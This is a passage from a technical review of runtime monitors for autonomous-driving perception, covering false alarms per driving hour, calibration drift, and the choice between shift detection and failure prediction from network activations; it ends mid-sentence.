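Liu and colleagues found that the taxed bet's median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations. To detect late shifts faster, they divide the initial wealth among many bettors, one for each possible start time, and each bettor waits until its start time to bet. The bettor that starts just after the shift has therefore lost nothing during the normal period. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, this method detected shifts two to five times as fast as earlier martingales, and unlike a CUSUM, it bounds the probability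 of ever raising a false alarm. Dividing the wealth lowers the natural log of the evidence by roughly the log of the number of normal frames. For an hour of video, that is ln 36,000 ≈ 10.5, and since each bet can at most double the evidence, the extra delay is at least 15 frames.

All these guarantees assume independent scores, and the experiments of Kuang and Xia and of Liu and colleagues use artificial numbers or unrelated photographs, not video. Ten views of the same lorry would distort a fixed-reference martingale just as they distort the simple one. An engineer could give it one score per drive, but then n is the number of calibration drives, and Kuang and Xia prove that a small n limits every method that makes no assumption about the distribution of scores. If normal scores follow a Gaussian and the shift moves them by half a standard deviation, then with 20 calibration drives and a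 5% false-alarm limit, no such monitor can detect the shift more than 72% of the time, however long the car drives.

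## False alarms in ordinary driving

Most cars spend most of their time in conditions that resemble the training data. A shift monitor also scores frames recorded in these conditions, and any of them can trigger a false alarm.

### From flagged frames to alarms

At ten frames a second, even a small false-alarm rate flags many frames in an hour.

| False-alarm rate per frame | Flagged frames per hour | Total time flagged |
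|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 3 minutes |
| 1% | 360 | 36 seconds |
| 0.125% | 45 | 4.5 seconds |

The top row is the operating point behind FPR95 in the convention used here.

A driver experiences a run of consecutive flagged frames as one alarm. If 5% of frames were flagged independently, nearly every flagged frame would stand alone, and the driver would get about 1,710 alarms an hour. If the flagged frames came in runs of 50, there would be 36 alarms. A single three-minute tunnel could account for all 1,800 flagged frames in an hour and produce only one alarm. Because neighbouring frames are similar, the real number should be far below 1,710, but calculating it requires more than the per-frame rate.

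For this reason, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts alarm events, which are unbroken runs of flagged frames. An event is false if no hazard occurs during the run or in the following three seconds. The paper's monitor predicts collisions rather than distribution shift, but the same counting method would work for a shift monitor.

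False-alarm percentages are hard to compare when papers use different units. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 5.3% for short intervals and 10.0% for longer windows, both from the same setting of a model that predicts when automated driving will disengage. Neither figure is a rate per driving hour, according to the paper.

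Filtering over time removes many isolated alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tests a classifier that reads a driving model's latent features and flags dangerous situations. In 30 minutes of normal driving in the CARLA simulator, the classifier wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames. A hysteresis filter, which typically requires more evidence to start an alarm than to continue one, cut this to 0.98%. At ten frames a second, 0.98% is about 350 flagged frames an hour.

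### Why most alarms may be wrong

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is shifted, and a monitor catches 95% of shifted frames with a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are shifted and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal frames, so only 1.9% of its 5,090 flags are correct. At the same detection rate, 8.7% of flags would be correct with a 1% false-alarm rate, and 43% with a 0.125% false-alarm rate.

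Shifted frames also come in clusters. If one frame in 1,000 is shifted, those frames could all come from one foggy hour in every 1,000 hours of driving. A monitor that combines evidence over many frames should detect that hour easily. But if it raises one false alarm per clear hour, the driver gets 999 false alarms for each correct one. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

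Stocco and Calzana's tests of the SelfOracle monitor show how the base rate of failures affects the share of alarms that are correct. With the steering network DAVE-2, there were 196 failures to predict, and 33% of alarms preceded one. With another network, Chauffeur, there were only 121 failures, and 20% of alarms preceded one, even though the monitor caught more of Chauffeur's failures (81% against 76%) and had a lower false-alarm rate. When the driving network improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms can be wrong even if the monitor hasn't changed.

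A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still raise tens of thousands of false alarms an hour. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* sets its surveillance monitors to catch 90% of abnormal frames and counts false alarms at ten frames a second. The median was 26,406 false alarms an hour when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, and 32,456 when they came from different ones. A monitor that scored frames at random would raise 32,400. These figures do not predict what would happen in a car, because they come from surveillance footage and the abnormal events are often small, but they show why evaluations should report false alarms per hour alongside AUROC.

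### A laboratory race track

Cheng calls a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for automated driving. On his laboratory race track, a network steered by choosing waypoints from camera images, while a monitor used activations to detect darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. His best case with a standard monitor was a false-alarm rate of 0.62%, compared with 0.125% for a robust monitor. At ten frames a second, that difference would reduce the number of flagged frames from 223 to 45 an hour.

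This physical evidence is useful but very limited. Cheng describes the evaluation as preliminary and states neither the number of frames nor the length of the drives. The two percentages would fit five and one flagged frames out of 800, a difference of only four frames, or the same proportions of a larger set. He also doesn't report how often either monitor detected the added scenes. As with SelfOracle's simulated tracks, a low false-alarm rate on a closed circuit is weak evidence of a low rate on unfamiliar streets.

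### SelfOracle in altered weather

SelfOracle's tests are larger but use a simulator. The table compares its variational autoencoder's false-alarm rates in the sunny training weather with those in altered light and weather on the same tracks.

| Rate the threshold was set for | Training weather | Altered weather |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The false-alarm rates in altered weather are more than twice and about five times the intended rates, although Stocco and Calzana consider them low and close to the intended ones. The rates are per window of 30 frames, or about three seconds. The analysis understates them because it leaves out further false-alarm windows that directly follow an alarm, on the grounds that the car would already be reacting.

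The published counts include 16,242 normal windows in altered weather, but the 11.9% false alarm rate is a share of only 8,649 of them. If the other 7,593 were all continuations of a false alarm, as the stated rule implies, the monitor was in alarm for 53% of the normal windows. At the 1% setting, the same calculation gives 31%.

The 16,242 windows add up to about 13.5 hours, during which the monitor raised 1,027 separate false alarms at the 5% setting. That is roughly 76 an hour, each lasting 25 seconds on average, which would be too many for passengers to tolerate if the car slowed down for every alarm.

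### Where the false alarms come from

SelfOracle's false alarms come partly from narrow calibration data. Its threshold is based on laps in sunshine, so it makes no allowance for how scores vary in drizzle or at dusk. Better calibration methods rank scores more carefully, but they cannot make up for conditions the engineers never recorded.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can depend strongly on the recordings used to measure it. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) tested detectors for tampering with fixed cameras. A simple detector that compares image histograms raised no false alarms in 8.61 hours of ordinary video. With the same threshold, it raised about 46 an hour in 29 minutes of footage with camera shake, bad weather, moving cameras and air turbulence.

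Light and season change more slowly. If engineers calibrate a monitor in June, the low sun, bare trees and wet roads of November can raise the average score, perhaps by a fraction of a standard deviation, without making any single frame look unusual.

| Original false-alarm rate | Mean rises by half a standard deviation | Mean rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
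| 0.125% | 0.58% | 2.2% |

When scores rise, the false-alarm rate increases proportionally more at strict thresholds. A rise of one standard deviation multiplies a rate of 5% by about five and a rate of 0.125% by about 17. A very low false-alarm rate measured over a few weeks is therefore especially sensitive to later shifts in scores.

*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes how driving data become outdated as new types of vehicle and small electric vehicles appear on the road, and how older data lose value when the sensors or their calibration differ. The paper discusses training sets, but a monitor's calibration set becomes outdated in the same way.

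Sensor ageing affects one car at a time. A scratched lens or a pitted windscreen changes every frame that the car records, so its monitor may stay in alarm for weeks. If this happens to 1% of a fleet and the other cars have no false alarms, the fleet's average false-alarm rate is 1% of frames, even though no car has that rate. A manufacturer would also need to know how the rate varies across vehicles.

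Engineers can update the threshold or the model of normal data as conditions change. Henriksson and colleagues cite 2020 work by Stocco and Tonella in which an anomaly detector that kept learning raised fewer false alarms without losing accuracy. But if a lens clouds over gradually, an updated detector can come to treat the cloudy images as normal. Engineers could detect this drift by keeping the original calibration frames and comparing the current score with both the original and updated sets, though they would later have to decide which changes to accept.

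False alarms from rare but harmless scenes are harder to eliminate because there are so many kinds of these scenes. Reis and colleagues note that recorded driving consists mostly of common situations and contains few novel ones. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of harmless but unusual scene, such as a carnival float or a street covered in blossom, and a car meets each kind once every 10,000 hours on average. The car would then meet one such scene an hour on average. A thousand hours of calibration driving would include only about 10% of the kinds, and the car would still meet a kind missing from the calibration data about 0.9 times an hour. Ten times as much calibration driving would reduce that rate only to about 0.37 an hour.

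### Alarms on harmless shifts

The carnival float is absent from the training data, so an alarm on it isn't obviously false. SelfOracle's results depend heavily on whether such alarms count as false. Its windows in altered weather count as normal because no crash or departure from the road followed soon afterwards, yet many of them show rain, snow, fog or darkness that the training laps lacked. The monitor raised an alarm in more than half of these windows, and although those alarms were wrong as predictions of failure, many were correct as detections of shift.

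Guérin and colleagues distinguish the aim of rejecting unfamiliar inputs from that of rejecting inputs the network gets wrong. An alarm can be correct under one aim and false under the other, as may be true of the interval monitor's alarms on every KITTI frame.

Monitors also differ in how they respond to shifts that don't cause driving failures. *MarMot* (2023) tests this with altered camera images on LeoRover, a small wheeled robot. Alarms on these images count as false only because the robot kept driving properly. MarMot changes an image in a known way and checks whether the driving network's output changes as expected. Its image-flipping check had a false alarm rate of 50%, and its reduced-brightness check had a rate of 23%. One version of SelfOracle stayed below 10%.

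The definition of a false alarm should depend on what the alarm does. An alarm on a harmless carnival float is a success if it saves the frame for later study. If it stops the car in traffic, it affects the passengers as a false alarm would, even though the monitor classified the frame correctly. For responses between these two, there is an argument for caution, because nobody knows during the drive that a shift is harmless. A network that has handled ten minutes of snow may still miss the next pedestrian, and its maker may have no test results from snow.

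A single false-alarm rate hides this choice. Researchers could report one rate for frames that match the training conditions and another for shifted frames on which the perception output was still correct. Stocco and Calzana come close to this by listing training weather and altered weather separately, so their results are more informative than a pooled rate would be.

### How much driving a low rate requires

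If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This probability is 5% when λ ≈ 3/T, so if a T-hour test produces no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/T per hour.

| Normal driving or video without a false alarm | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 13 minutes | 14 per hour |
| 50 minutes | 3.6 per hour |
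| 9.09 hours | 0.33 per hour |
| 3,000 hours | 1 per 1,000 hours |

The 13 minutes are roughly the total length of the normal episodes in Cai and Koutsoukos' braking test. The 9.09 hours come from the camera-tampering study, whose best detector raised no false alarms in that time. That result is still consistent with a rate as high as 0.33 false alarms an hour, or almost eight in 24 hours of driving.

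The 50 minutes are the validation part of nuScenes, a widely used collection of real driving. Xiong and colleagues say they cannot measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour on so little driving, so they report results at much higher rates. With one false alarm every two minutes, their best collision monitor detected between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. Each recording is also only 20 seconds long, so no event can last longer than that.

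*BATON* (2026) shows that longer recordings allow a more practical measure, the share of events caught at a fixed number of false alarms per hour. It tests models that predict when control will pass between the driver and the automation, using about 17 hours of ordinary driving. At one false alarm per hour, the best models caught between 2% and 28% of the events, depending on the task. These events are too different from distribution shift for the results to indicate how well a shift monitor would do, but shift monitors could be evaluated in the same way.

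BDD100K is large and varied, but researchers have not used it in a way that measures false alarms in ordinary driving either. Henriksson and colleagues used 3,643 separate images from it, so their results cannot give a rate of alarms per hour. They conclude that a whole collection can count as out-of-distribution, but that judging a single image remains difficult. Their segmenters were trained on Cityscapes, so every BDD100K image came from a new camera and country, and even a count of flagged images would not have given a false-alarm rate for ordinary driving. A proper test would fit and calibrate the monitor on some drives from one collection, then count alarms on other drives from the same collection.

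### Silent monitoring in customers' cars

A manufacturer can quickly collect thousands of hours of driving by running a monitor in the background, where its alarms trigger data saving but don't affect the car. A hundred cars that each drive an hour a day provide 3,000 hours in a month. Reis and colleagues say that selecting data in this way is necessary because a vehicle can record and transmit only a small part of its sensor stream. Some of the triggers they list detect specific signals, such as a hard impact or a particular object. Others, including anomaly detectors, compare the new frame with an existing dataset, as a shift monitor does.

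False alarms matter much less when the monitor selects frames to upload. In the base-rate example, only 1.9% of the monitor's alarms were correct, which would make it useless for warning the driver. But only 0.1% of frames in the stream are shifted, so a selected frame is about 19 times as likely to be shifted as one chosen at random. Engineers can set the threshold according to how much data they can upload.

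The best-known silent system is Tesla's "shadow mode". *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes how Tesla uses it to run new networks in customers' cars and collect data for retraining. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), shadow mode selects cases where the network's prediction differs from what the human driver does. That survey calls these cases out-of-distribution, but disagreement is not a reliable sign of distribution shift. A driver and a network can disagree about when to change lanes on a familiar road, and they may still agree in thick fog. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes something closer to a shift monitor, in which detectors trained only on normal driving data help select data in the car alongside shadow mode. It reports no alarm rates for these detectors.

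Silent monitoring could also provide the missing false-alarm rate. Engineers would have to review the saved frames to decide which alarms were false, and they would need a random sample of unflagged frames to estimate how many shifted frames the monitor misses. That sample would have to be large, because in the base-rate example the monitor misses one shifted frame in every 20,000 frames.

No arXiv preprint appears to report a fleet-wide false-alarm rate for an activation-based shift monitor. Manufacturers may have such figures in their own records or have published them elsewhere. Results from race tracks, simulators and public datasets cannot replace a fleet-wide rate, because none of them covers many cars driving through a whole year of weather, with ageing cameras and on unfamiliar streets.

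## Predicting perception failures from the same activations

Shift monitors are trained to recognize normal frames, without information about which frames the perception network gets wrong. A *failure predictor* uses similar activations but is trained with that information. Engineers compare the network's output with the correct labels, mark each frame as a success or a failure, and train a classifier to predict the mark. Ideally, the classifier raises no alarm in fog if the detector still finds every car, but raises one on a familiar street if the detector has missed a half-hidden cyclist. Whether a car needs a failure predictor more than a shift monitor is disputed.

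### From labelled frames to a classifier

Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, in *Introspection of 2D Object Detection using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, laid out the usual pipeline in 2023:

1. Split a labelled driving dataset into parts of 60%, 20% and 20%. Train the detector on the largest part, then freeze its weights.
2. Run the frozen detector on the second part. Store its activations and mark each frame by comparing the predicted boxes with the labels.
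3. Train a small classifier to predict the mark from the activations alone.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining part, which neither network has seen.

The second part has to be separate because a detector makes fewer, and perhaps different, mistakes on the frames it trained on. The method therefore needs more labelled data than a shift monitor does, and the data must contain enough failures to learn from.

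### One frame, several labels

How a frame is marked depends on what counts as a failure. One common measure is *mean average precision* (mAP), which is the mean of the average precision for each object class. Average precision combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. If the detector draws no false boxes, average precision is roughly the share of objects it finds.

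Suppose a frame contains five cars, a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign. The detector finds the pedestrian and four cars and draws no false boxes. The car it misses is parked eight metres to the side of the vehicle's path. A separate sign detector misses the sign. Whether this frame counts as a failure depends on which of the definitions below is applied, and researchers have used all of them.

| Definition of failure | Label |
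|---|---|
| mAP below 0.5 | success (mAP is 0.9) |
| mAP among the lowest in the dataset | depends on the other frames |
| Any missed road user | failure |
| Any missed road user within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side | success |
| A missed traffic sign | failure, at the sign's position |

If the detector instead finds all five cars but misses the pedestrian, the two classes score 1 and 0. The mAP is then 0.5, which is not below the limit, so the frame still counts as a success. Because mAP can hide misses like this, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) switched to counting any missed object as a failure in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*.

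Under that definition, frames with more objects are more likely to count as failures. If a detector finds each object independently with 95% probability, it fails on 5% of frames with one object and 64% of frames with twenty. A classifier can therefore score well partly by recognizing crowded streets.

### From a forest drone to lidar

Early work predicted failures from images rather than activations. In *Introspective Perception* (2016), Daftry, Zeng and colleagues flew a drone through a forest with a mapping system that estimated depth from a single camera. They trained a separate network on images and image motion to predict the map's reliability, measured as the share of possible flight paths that the mapping system correctly classified as safe or unsafe. A stereo camera supplied the correct answers, so nobody had to label frames by hand. When the predicted failure score passed 0.5, the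 drone shifted position without turning to get a better view.

*Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) uses a traffic-sign detector's own activations to find signs it missed. When the detector misses a sign, its activations are often still high at the sign's position. The method finds such regions in one activation map, takes the largest value of each of 4,640 channels within each region, and trains a classifier to separate missed signs from irrelevant regions. With thresholds that caught 80% of the misses, 90% of alarms were correct in clear weather, 89% in simulated rain and 77% in simulated fog. The drop in fog understates how much the classifier got worse, because the detector missed 60% of signs in fog and only 25% in clear weather, and more misses should make a larger share of alarms correct. The 80% counts only missed signs that produced a region of high activation.

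These alarms concern regions, although Rahman and colleagues suggest handing over control if the alarms become more frequent. Their next method, from *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020), applies to whole frames. They summarise each channel of the last backbone layer by its mean, maximum and standard deviation, and train a classifier to recognise the frames with the lowest mAP. They also tested the detector and classifier together on a dataset that neither had trained on. The table gives the AUROC for two backbone sizes. Here, AUROC measures how well the score separates failures from successes.

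| Trained on | Used on | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.902 | 0.846 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.820 | 0.795 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.856 | 0.825 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.696 | 0.587 |

Failure prediction survived the move from KITTI to BDD100K but not the move in the other direction. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that the share of failures caught was higher on unfamiliar data, and in the worst case in the table it was 81%. However, a classifier can catch most failures by flagging most frames. If an ROC curve bends only one way and passes through a point with catch rate t and false-alarm rate f, the area under it is at least (1 + t − f)/2. Therefore

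f ≥ 1 + t − 2 · AUROC.

With t = 0.814 and an AUROC of 0.587, the classifier must have flagged at least 64% of the acceptable frames.

In the same study, Rahman and colleagues also tested a much simpler predictor that deserves more attention than it got. They expected crowded frames to fail more often, so they used the number of confident boxes as a failure score. On KITTI this gave AUROCs of 0.128 and 0.110, far below chance. Reversing the score, so that few boxes signal a failure, gives 0.872 and 0.890. For ResNet-50, the reversed score beats every trained classifier in the comparison. The direction might not hold on other data, but the result shows that much of a good AUROC can come from a simple count.

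In their 2023 camera study, Yatbaz and colleagues stopped pooling activations. They set the weaker activations in the last backbone layer to zero and gave the full activation maps to a classifier. They counted a frame as a failure if its mAP was below 0.5. On BDD100K, this pruning raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.810 and cut the share of missed failures from 24% to 11%. Much of the drop in missed failures may be due to luck with the threshold, since pruning slightly more or less gave almost the same AUROC but missed 23% to 24% of failures. On KITTI, the AUROC also rose, from 0.807 to 0.841, but the share of missed failures increased from 37% to 49%. The KITTI percentages are consistent with 36 and 48 misses out of 98 failures, which is a small sample.

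Predicting failures in lidar detectors required activations from earlier layers. In the 2024 lidar study, Yatbaz and colleagues trained classifiers on activation maps from different layers. Fewer than 1% of the activations were non-zero, because laser points are sparse. The results below are for the CenterPoint detector on nuScenes.

| Activations used | AUROC | Failures caught | False-alarm rate |
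|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled statistics, last layer | 0.732 | 92% | 74% |
| Full maps, last layer | 0.892 | 86% | 29% |
| Full maps, middle layer | 0.933 | 91% | 21% |
| Input grid, middle and last layers combined | 0.929 | 86% | 14% |

Even 14% would be far too high for an alarm that interrupts the drive. The evidence for a missed object is usually local, and the table also suggests that averaging over the whole scan discards much of it.

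### Layer Feature Attention

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, return to pooled features for camera detectors but take them from four depths of the backbone. LFA stands for Layer Feature Attention. Pooling the four stages of a ResNet-50 gives vectors of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, and a learned linear map converts each to a common length. A small transformer block then combines them with an additional learned vector that serves as a summary. The weight of layer ℓ in the summary is proportional to

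exp(q · k_ℓ / √d),

where q comes from the summary vector, k_ℓ comes from the layer's vector, and d is their length. A two-layer network turns the summary into a verdict of error or no error. The whole predictor has 1.8 million parameters and runs in under a millisecond.

Keser and Knoll count a frame as an error if any labelled vehicle or person lacks a predicted box of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5. They tested the detectors DETR and Faster R-CNN, and compared their method with a classifier that reads only the last backbone layer.

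| Dataset and detector | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LFA | Error frames missed, last layer | Error frames missed, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.891 | 0.912 | 6% | 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.793 | 0.842 | 20% | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.774 | 0.805 | 33% | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.697 | 0.716 | 4% | 3% |

LFA has the highest AUROC in every setting, but on BDD100K, using activations adds at most 0.016 over a baseline that uses only the detector's output confidence. That baseline reached 0.798 with DETR and 0.701 with Faster R-CNN.

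The paper reports no false-alarm rates, so its low miss rates are hard to judge. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the ROC bound implies that an alarm that misses only 3% of error frames must also go off on at least 54% of the other frames, which makes it unusable.

With DETR on KITTI, LFA missed more than three times as many error frames as the last-layer classifier. Keser and Knoll attribute this to DETR's accuracy, which leaves few error frames to learn from, but their other figures suggest that error frames were common. The last-layer classifier's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, was 0.952. If this score is for error frames, 96% of the classifier's alarms were correct. Given the ROC bound, this requires more than 80% of the test frames to be error frames. A poorly placed threshold seems a more likely explanation for LFA's misses, since LFA ranked the frames better than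 the last-layer classifier did.

Using several layers accounts for about half of the gain with Faster R-CNN on KITTI. A plain average of the four converted vectors reached an AUROC of 0.820, and attention raised it to 0.842. Attention learned to put half of its weight on the second stage on KITTI, and two thirds on the third stage on BDD100K. Keser and Knoll suggest that deeper features are more robust to BDD100K's varied weather and light. The earliest stage received almost no weight on either dataset, in contrast to the lidar results.

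Some of the predictor's false alarms were on frames with incomplete labels, such as one with unlabelled distant vehicles. The paper treats these alarms as possible signs of perception gaps, but the detector had found the unlabelled vehicles, so adding the missing labels would not turn those detections into errors.

Each predictor was trained and tested on frames from the same dataset, with the same cameras. The results show that pooled activations carry information about errors in familiar conditions. They provide little evidence about performance in fog, in a new country or with a replaced camera, and the 2020 results from BDD100K to KITTI are a reason not to assume the ranking would hold.

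### Measured false alarms

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports false alarms over a range of thresholds. It summarises each channel of CenterPoint's activations by five statistics and feeds the statistics from four successive scans, taken half a second apart, to a small network. The only failures it counts are missed road users in the corridor ahead of the car. The data come from nuScenes and are split by scene, so near-identical frames cannot appear in both training and testing.

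| Failures caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

About 15% of the test frames were failures, so at the 80% setting, 22% of alarms would be correct, compared with 15% of alarms raised at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using TRIM as one signal among several rather than as an alarm on its own.

Using four scans instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The best AUROC is far below the 0.933 from the 2024 study of the same detector, but the two figures come from different tasks. TRIM pools its activations, uses a narrower region and accepts any predicted centre within three metres of the true one.

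TRIM's experiments also include a rare direct comparison between a distance score and a classifier trained on failure labels. The distance score, the average squared distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames, is similar to a nearest-neighbour shift monitor and reached an AUROC of 0.617. The classifier reached 0.679 using the same features from a single scan. Distance alone therefore achieved about two thirds of the classifier's improvement over chance.

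### Stored examples of correct and missed inputs

A monitor can also use failures without training a classifier on them. *SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) does this for image classifiers. For each class, it collects activation vectors from correctly classified training images and from images of that class that the network assigned to another class. It keeps the most typical correct vectors, about 10% of the training set, and computes the distances among them and the distances from them to the misclassified examples. These two sets of distances overlap, and the alarm threshold is the mean of the distances in the overlap plus one standard deviation. At runtime, the monitor raises an alarm if a new vector's average distance from the stored vectors exceeds the threshold for the predicted class.

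The missed examples affect only the threshold, and the score is still an ordinary distance. This makes the method easy to set up, but a network that has nearly memorised its training images leaves few missed examples for setting the threshold. If a class has none, the method uses the largest distance among that class's correct vectors as the threshold.

Ferreira and colleagues ran 38 tests on small photographs and digits, and counted an alarm as correct only when the classifier was wrong. On new kinds of object, SENA tied with Henzinger and colleagues' boxes for the best average rank among five methods. Under changes such as blur, brightness and rotation, the boxes ranked 1.6 on average and SENA 2.5, and both raised many false alarms. These tests are the closest to weather and camera changes, and in them SENA had no advantage over the boxes, even though it uses information about past mistakes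 and they do not. Using SENA on street frames would also require a substitute for the predicted class, as using the original boxes does.

### Evidence from a simulated robot arm

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies a network outside driving, OpenVLA, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulation, covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced completed tasks from 57 to 17 out of 100. A linear classifier on one layer's activations separated the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. When the image was shifted sideways or vertically instead, the same classifier's AUROC was only 0.689.

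Mahato and Ren stress that even the 0.972 does not measure prediction on new episodes, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and random seed. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from unaltered runs, the classifier still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode in those same runs. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed 43 of the 100 tasks with unaltered images in the main test.

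## Whether to monitor for shift or for failure

A frame can be shifted or not, and the perception output for it can be right or wrong. This gives four cases.

| Frame | Output | Driving example | Ideal shift monitor | Ideal failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | Correct | Dry street at noon, every road user found | No alarm | No alarm |
| Like the training data | Wrong | Same street, a cyclist half hidden by a van missed | No alarm | Alarm |
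| Shifted | Correct | Light snow that the training data lacked, every road user found | Alarm | No alarm |
| Shifted | Wrong | Thick fog, a pedestrian ahead missed | Alarm | Alarm |

The two ideal monitors give different results only for the cyclist and the light snow. How much this matters depends on how often such cases occur and how serious each mistake is.

### Judging monitors by errors

Guérin and colleagues argue from the purpose of a monitor, which is to stop wrong outputs from reaching the rest of the system. They call the inputs on which a network is right its *scope*, and the task of rejecting all other inputs *out-of-model-scope* (OMS) detection. Scope is specific to each network, so if a carmaker trains two detectors on the same images, an ideal shift monitor is the same for both, but each detector needs its own ideal failure predictor.

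In their view, researchers adopted shift detection as a stand-in for this task because they assumed that a network handles whatever its training data covers and nothing else. The stand-in is inexact because a network can fail without a shift, as with the missed cyclist, and can work correctly despite one, as with the light snow. Shift guarantees an error only when a classifier receives an object of an unknown class, because none of its possible outputs is then correct.

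To measure the gap, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect shift detector by taking its outputs from the dataset labels. They used small photographs rather than street scenes, and paired each of three normal datasets with nine shifted ones. The shifted datasets contained new classes, altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) or adversarial changes designed to make the network err. Testing two network designs on each pair gave 54 scenarios. In most scenarios with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and it did worse on the other kinds of shift.

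In their tests, one classifier labeled 93.7% of the original images correctly, but only 55.2% of the same images after strong brightening. A perfect shift detector would reject every brightened copy and accept every original. It would catch 44.8 / (44.8 + 6.3) = 88% of the classifier's errors, but the classifier labeled 55% of the rejected images correctly.

These figures assume that half of the images are shifted. If only one frame in 1,000 were shifted and the error rates stayed the same, the perfect shift detector would catch 0.7% of errors, because nearly all of them would occur on ordinary frames. The experiment therefore understates the problem for a network that often errs in normal conditions, though the problem nearly disappears for one that almost never does. Ferreira and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey of safety monitoring that monitoring the input works well when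 the operational design domain (ODD) is clearly defined and the network is reliably free of errors inside it. Current street detectors do not meet the second condition.

Guérin and colleagues also tested whether shift detection scores identify the best monitor for catching errors. They ranked six monitors across the 54 scenarios, once by how well they detected shifted images and once by how well they detected misclassified images, and the two rankings differed. Henzinger and colleagues' boxes clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at catching shifts. ReAct, which clips the highest activations before computing a confidence score, helped mainly when the target was errors. An engineer who chose among these monitors by their shift scores could therefore have picked one that was not the best at catching errors.

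This conclusion is about how to score a monitor. An engineer can accept it and still build a monitor based on a distance or a box, since none of the six monitors learned from examples of failure. The only change the paper recommends to the fitting is to leave out training images that the network gets wrong. One of the paper's networks misclassified just 127 of its 50,000 training images. Across the 54 scenarios, leaving out such images raised the average share of errors that a simple box monitor caught from 75% to 77%, while its precision stayed at about 68%.

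The premise about purpose is the easiest to dispute, because some monitors only select frames for labelling. A car that drives into snow also has to choose a speed for the next several minutes. The right speed depends on how often the detector will err in snow, which cannot be determined from a verdict on the current frame. Guérin and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that a *set* of images could count as out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. They note that this definition could help detect a drop in performance over time.

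### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas build their alarm on that idea in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They call a shift *harmful* if it raises the error rate by more than a tolerance ε, and *benign* otherwise. Before deployment, engineers use labelled data to compute an upper confidence limit U on the normal error rate. During operation, they update a lower confidence limit L(t) on the average error rate so far and raise an alarm when

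L(t) > U + ε.

L(t) comes from a *confidence sequence*, a series of limits that all hold at once with high probability, so checking after every frame does not inflate the false-alarm rate. The method allows the error rate to drift but assumes independent observations, so consecutive video frames would cause the same problem as they do for martingales.

Suppose a detector errs on 10% of normal frames, U is 12.5% and ε is 5 percentage points. If fog raises the error rate to 30%, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 120 labelled frames from separate scenes to place the rate above U + ε = 17.5% with 97.5% confidence. That bound is valid only for a single check at a time fixed in advance. An average over the whole drive also reacts slowly. After 10,000 normal frames, it would take 6,000 foggy ones to bring the average to 17.5%. Starting a new test at every frame avoids this delay, but it guarantees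 only a minimum average time until a false alarm, as a CUSUM does.

In their experiments, how severe a shift looked was a poor guide to how much it harmed the network. Of three changes to handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image looked the mildest to a human but was the only one that consistently harmed the network. They also added three levels of fog to small photographs and tested a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels, which should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Only the thickest fog consistently lowered the share of sets containing the right label by more than 5 percentage points. An ideal shift monitor would have raised an alarm at all three levels.

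To test whether conformal martingales can distinguish harmful drift from benign drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas used a two-class problem in which they knew how each change affected the error rate. In one series, the share of the second class rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which was benign. In another, it rose from 50% to 85%, which was harmful. The martingales behaved similarly in both, even though their score used the correct labels and was designed to reflect worsening predictions. The growing reference set partly explains this, but even with a fixed one, a score that ignores errors would respond to benign shifts.

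The main obstacle to tracking the error rate in a car is that it needs correct labels. The method accepts late labels, and driving offers a few sources of them:

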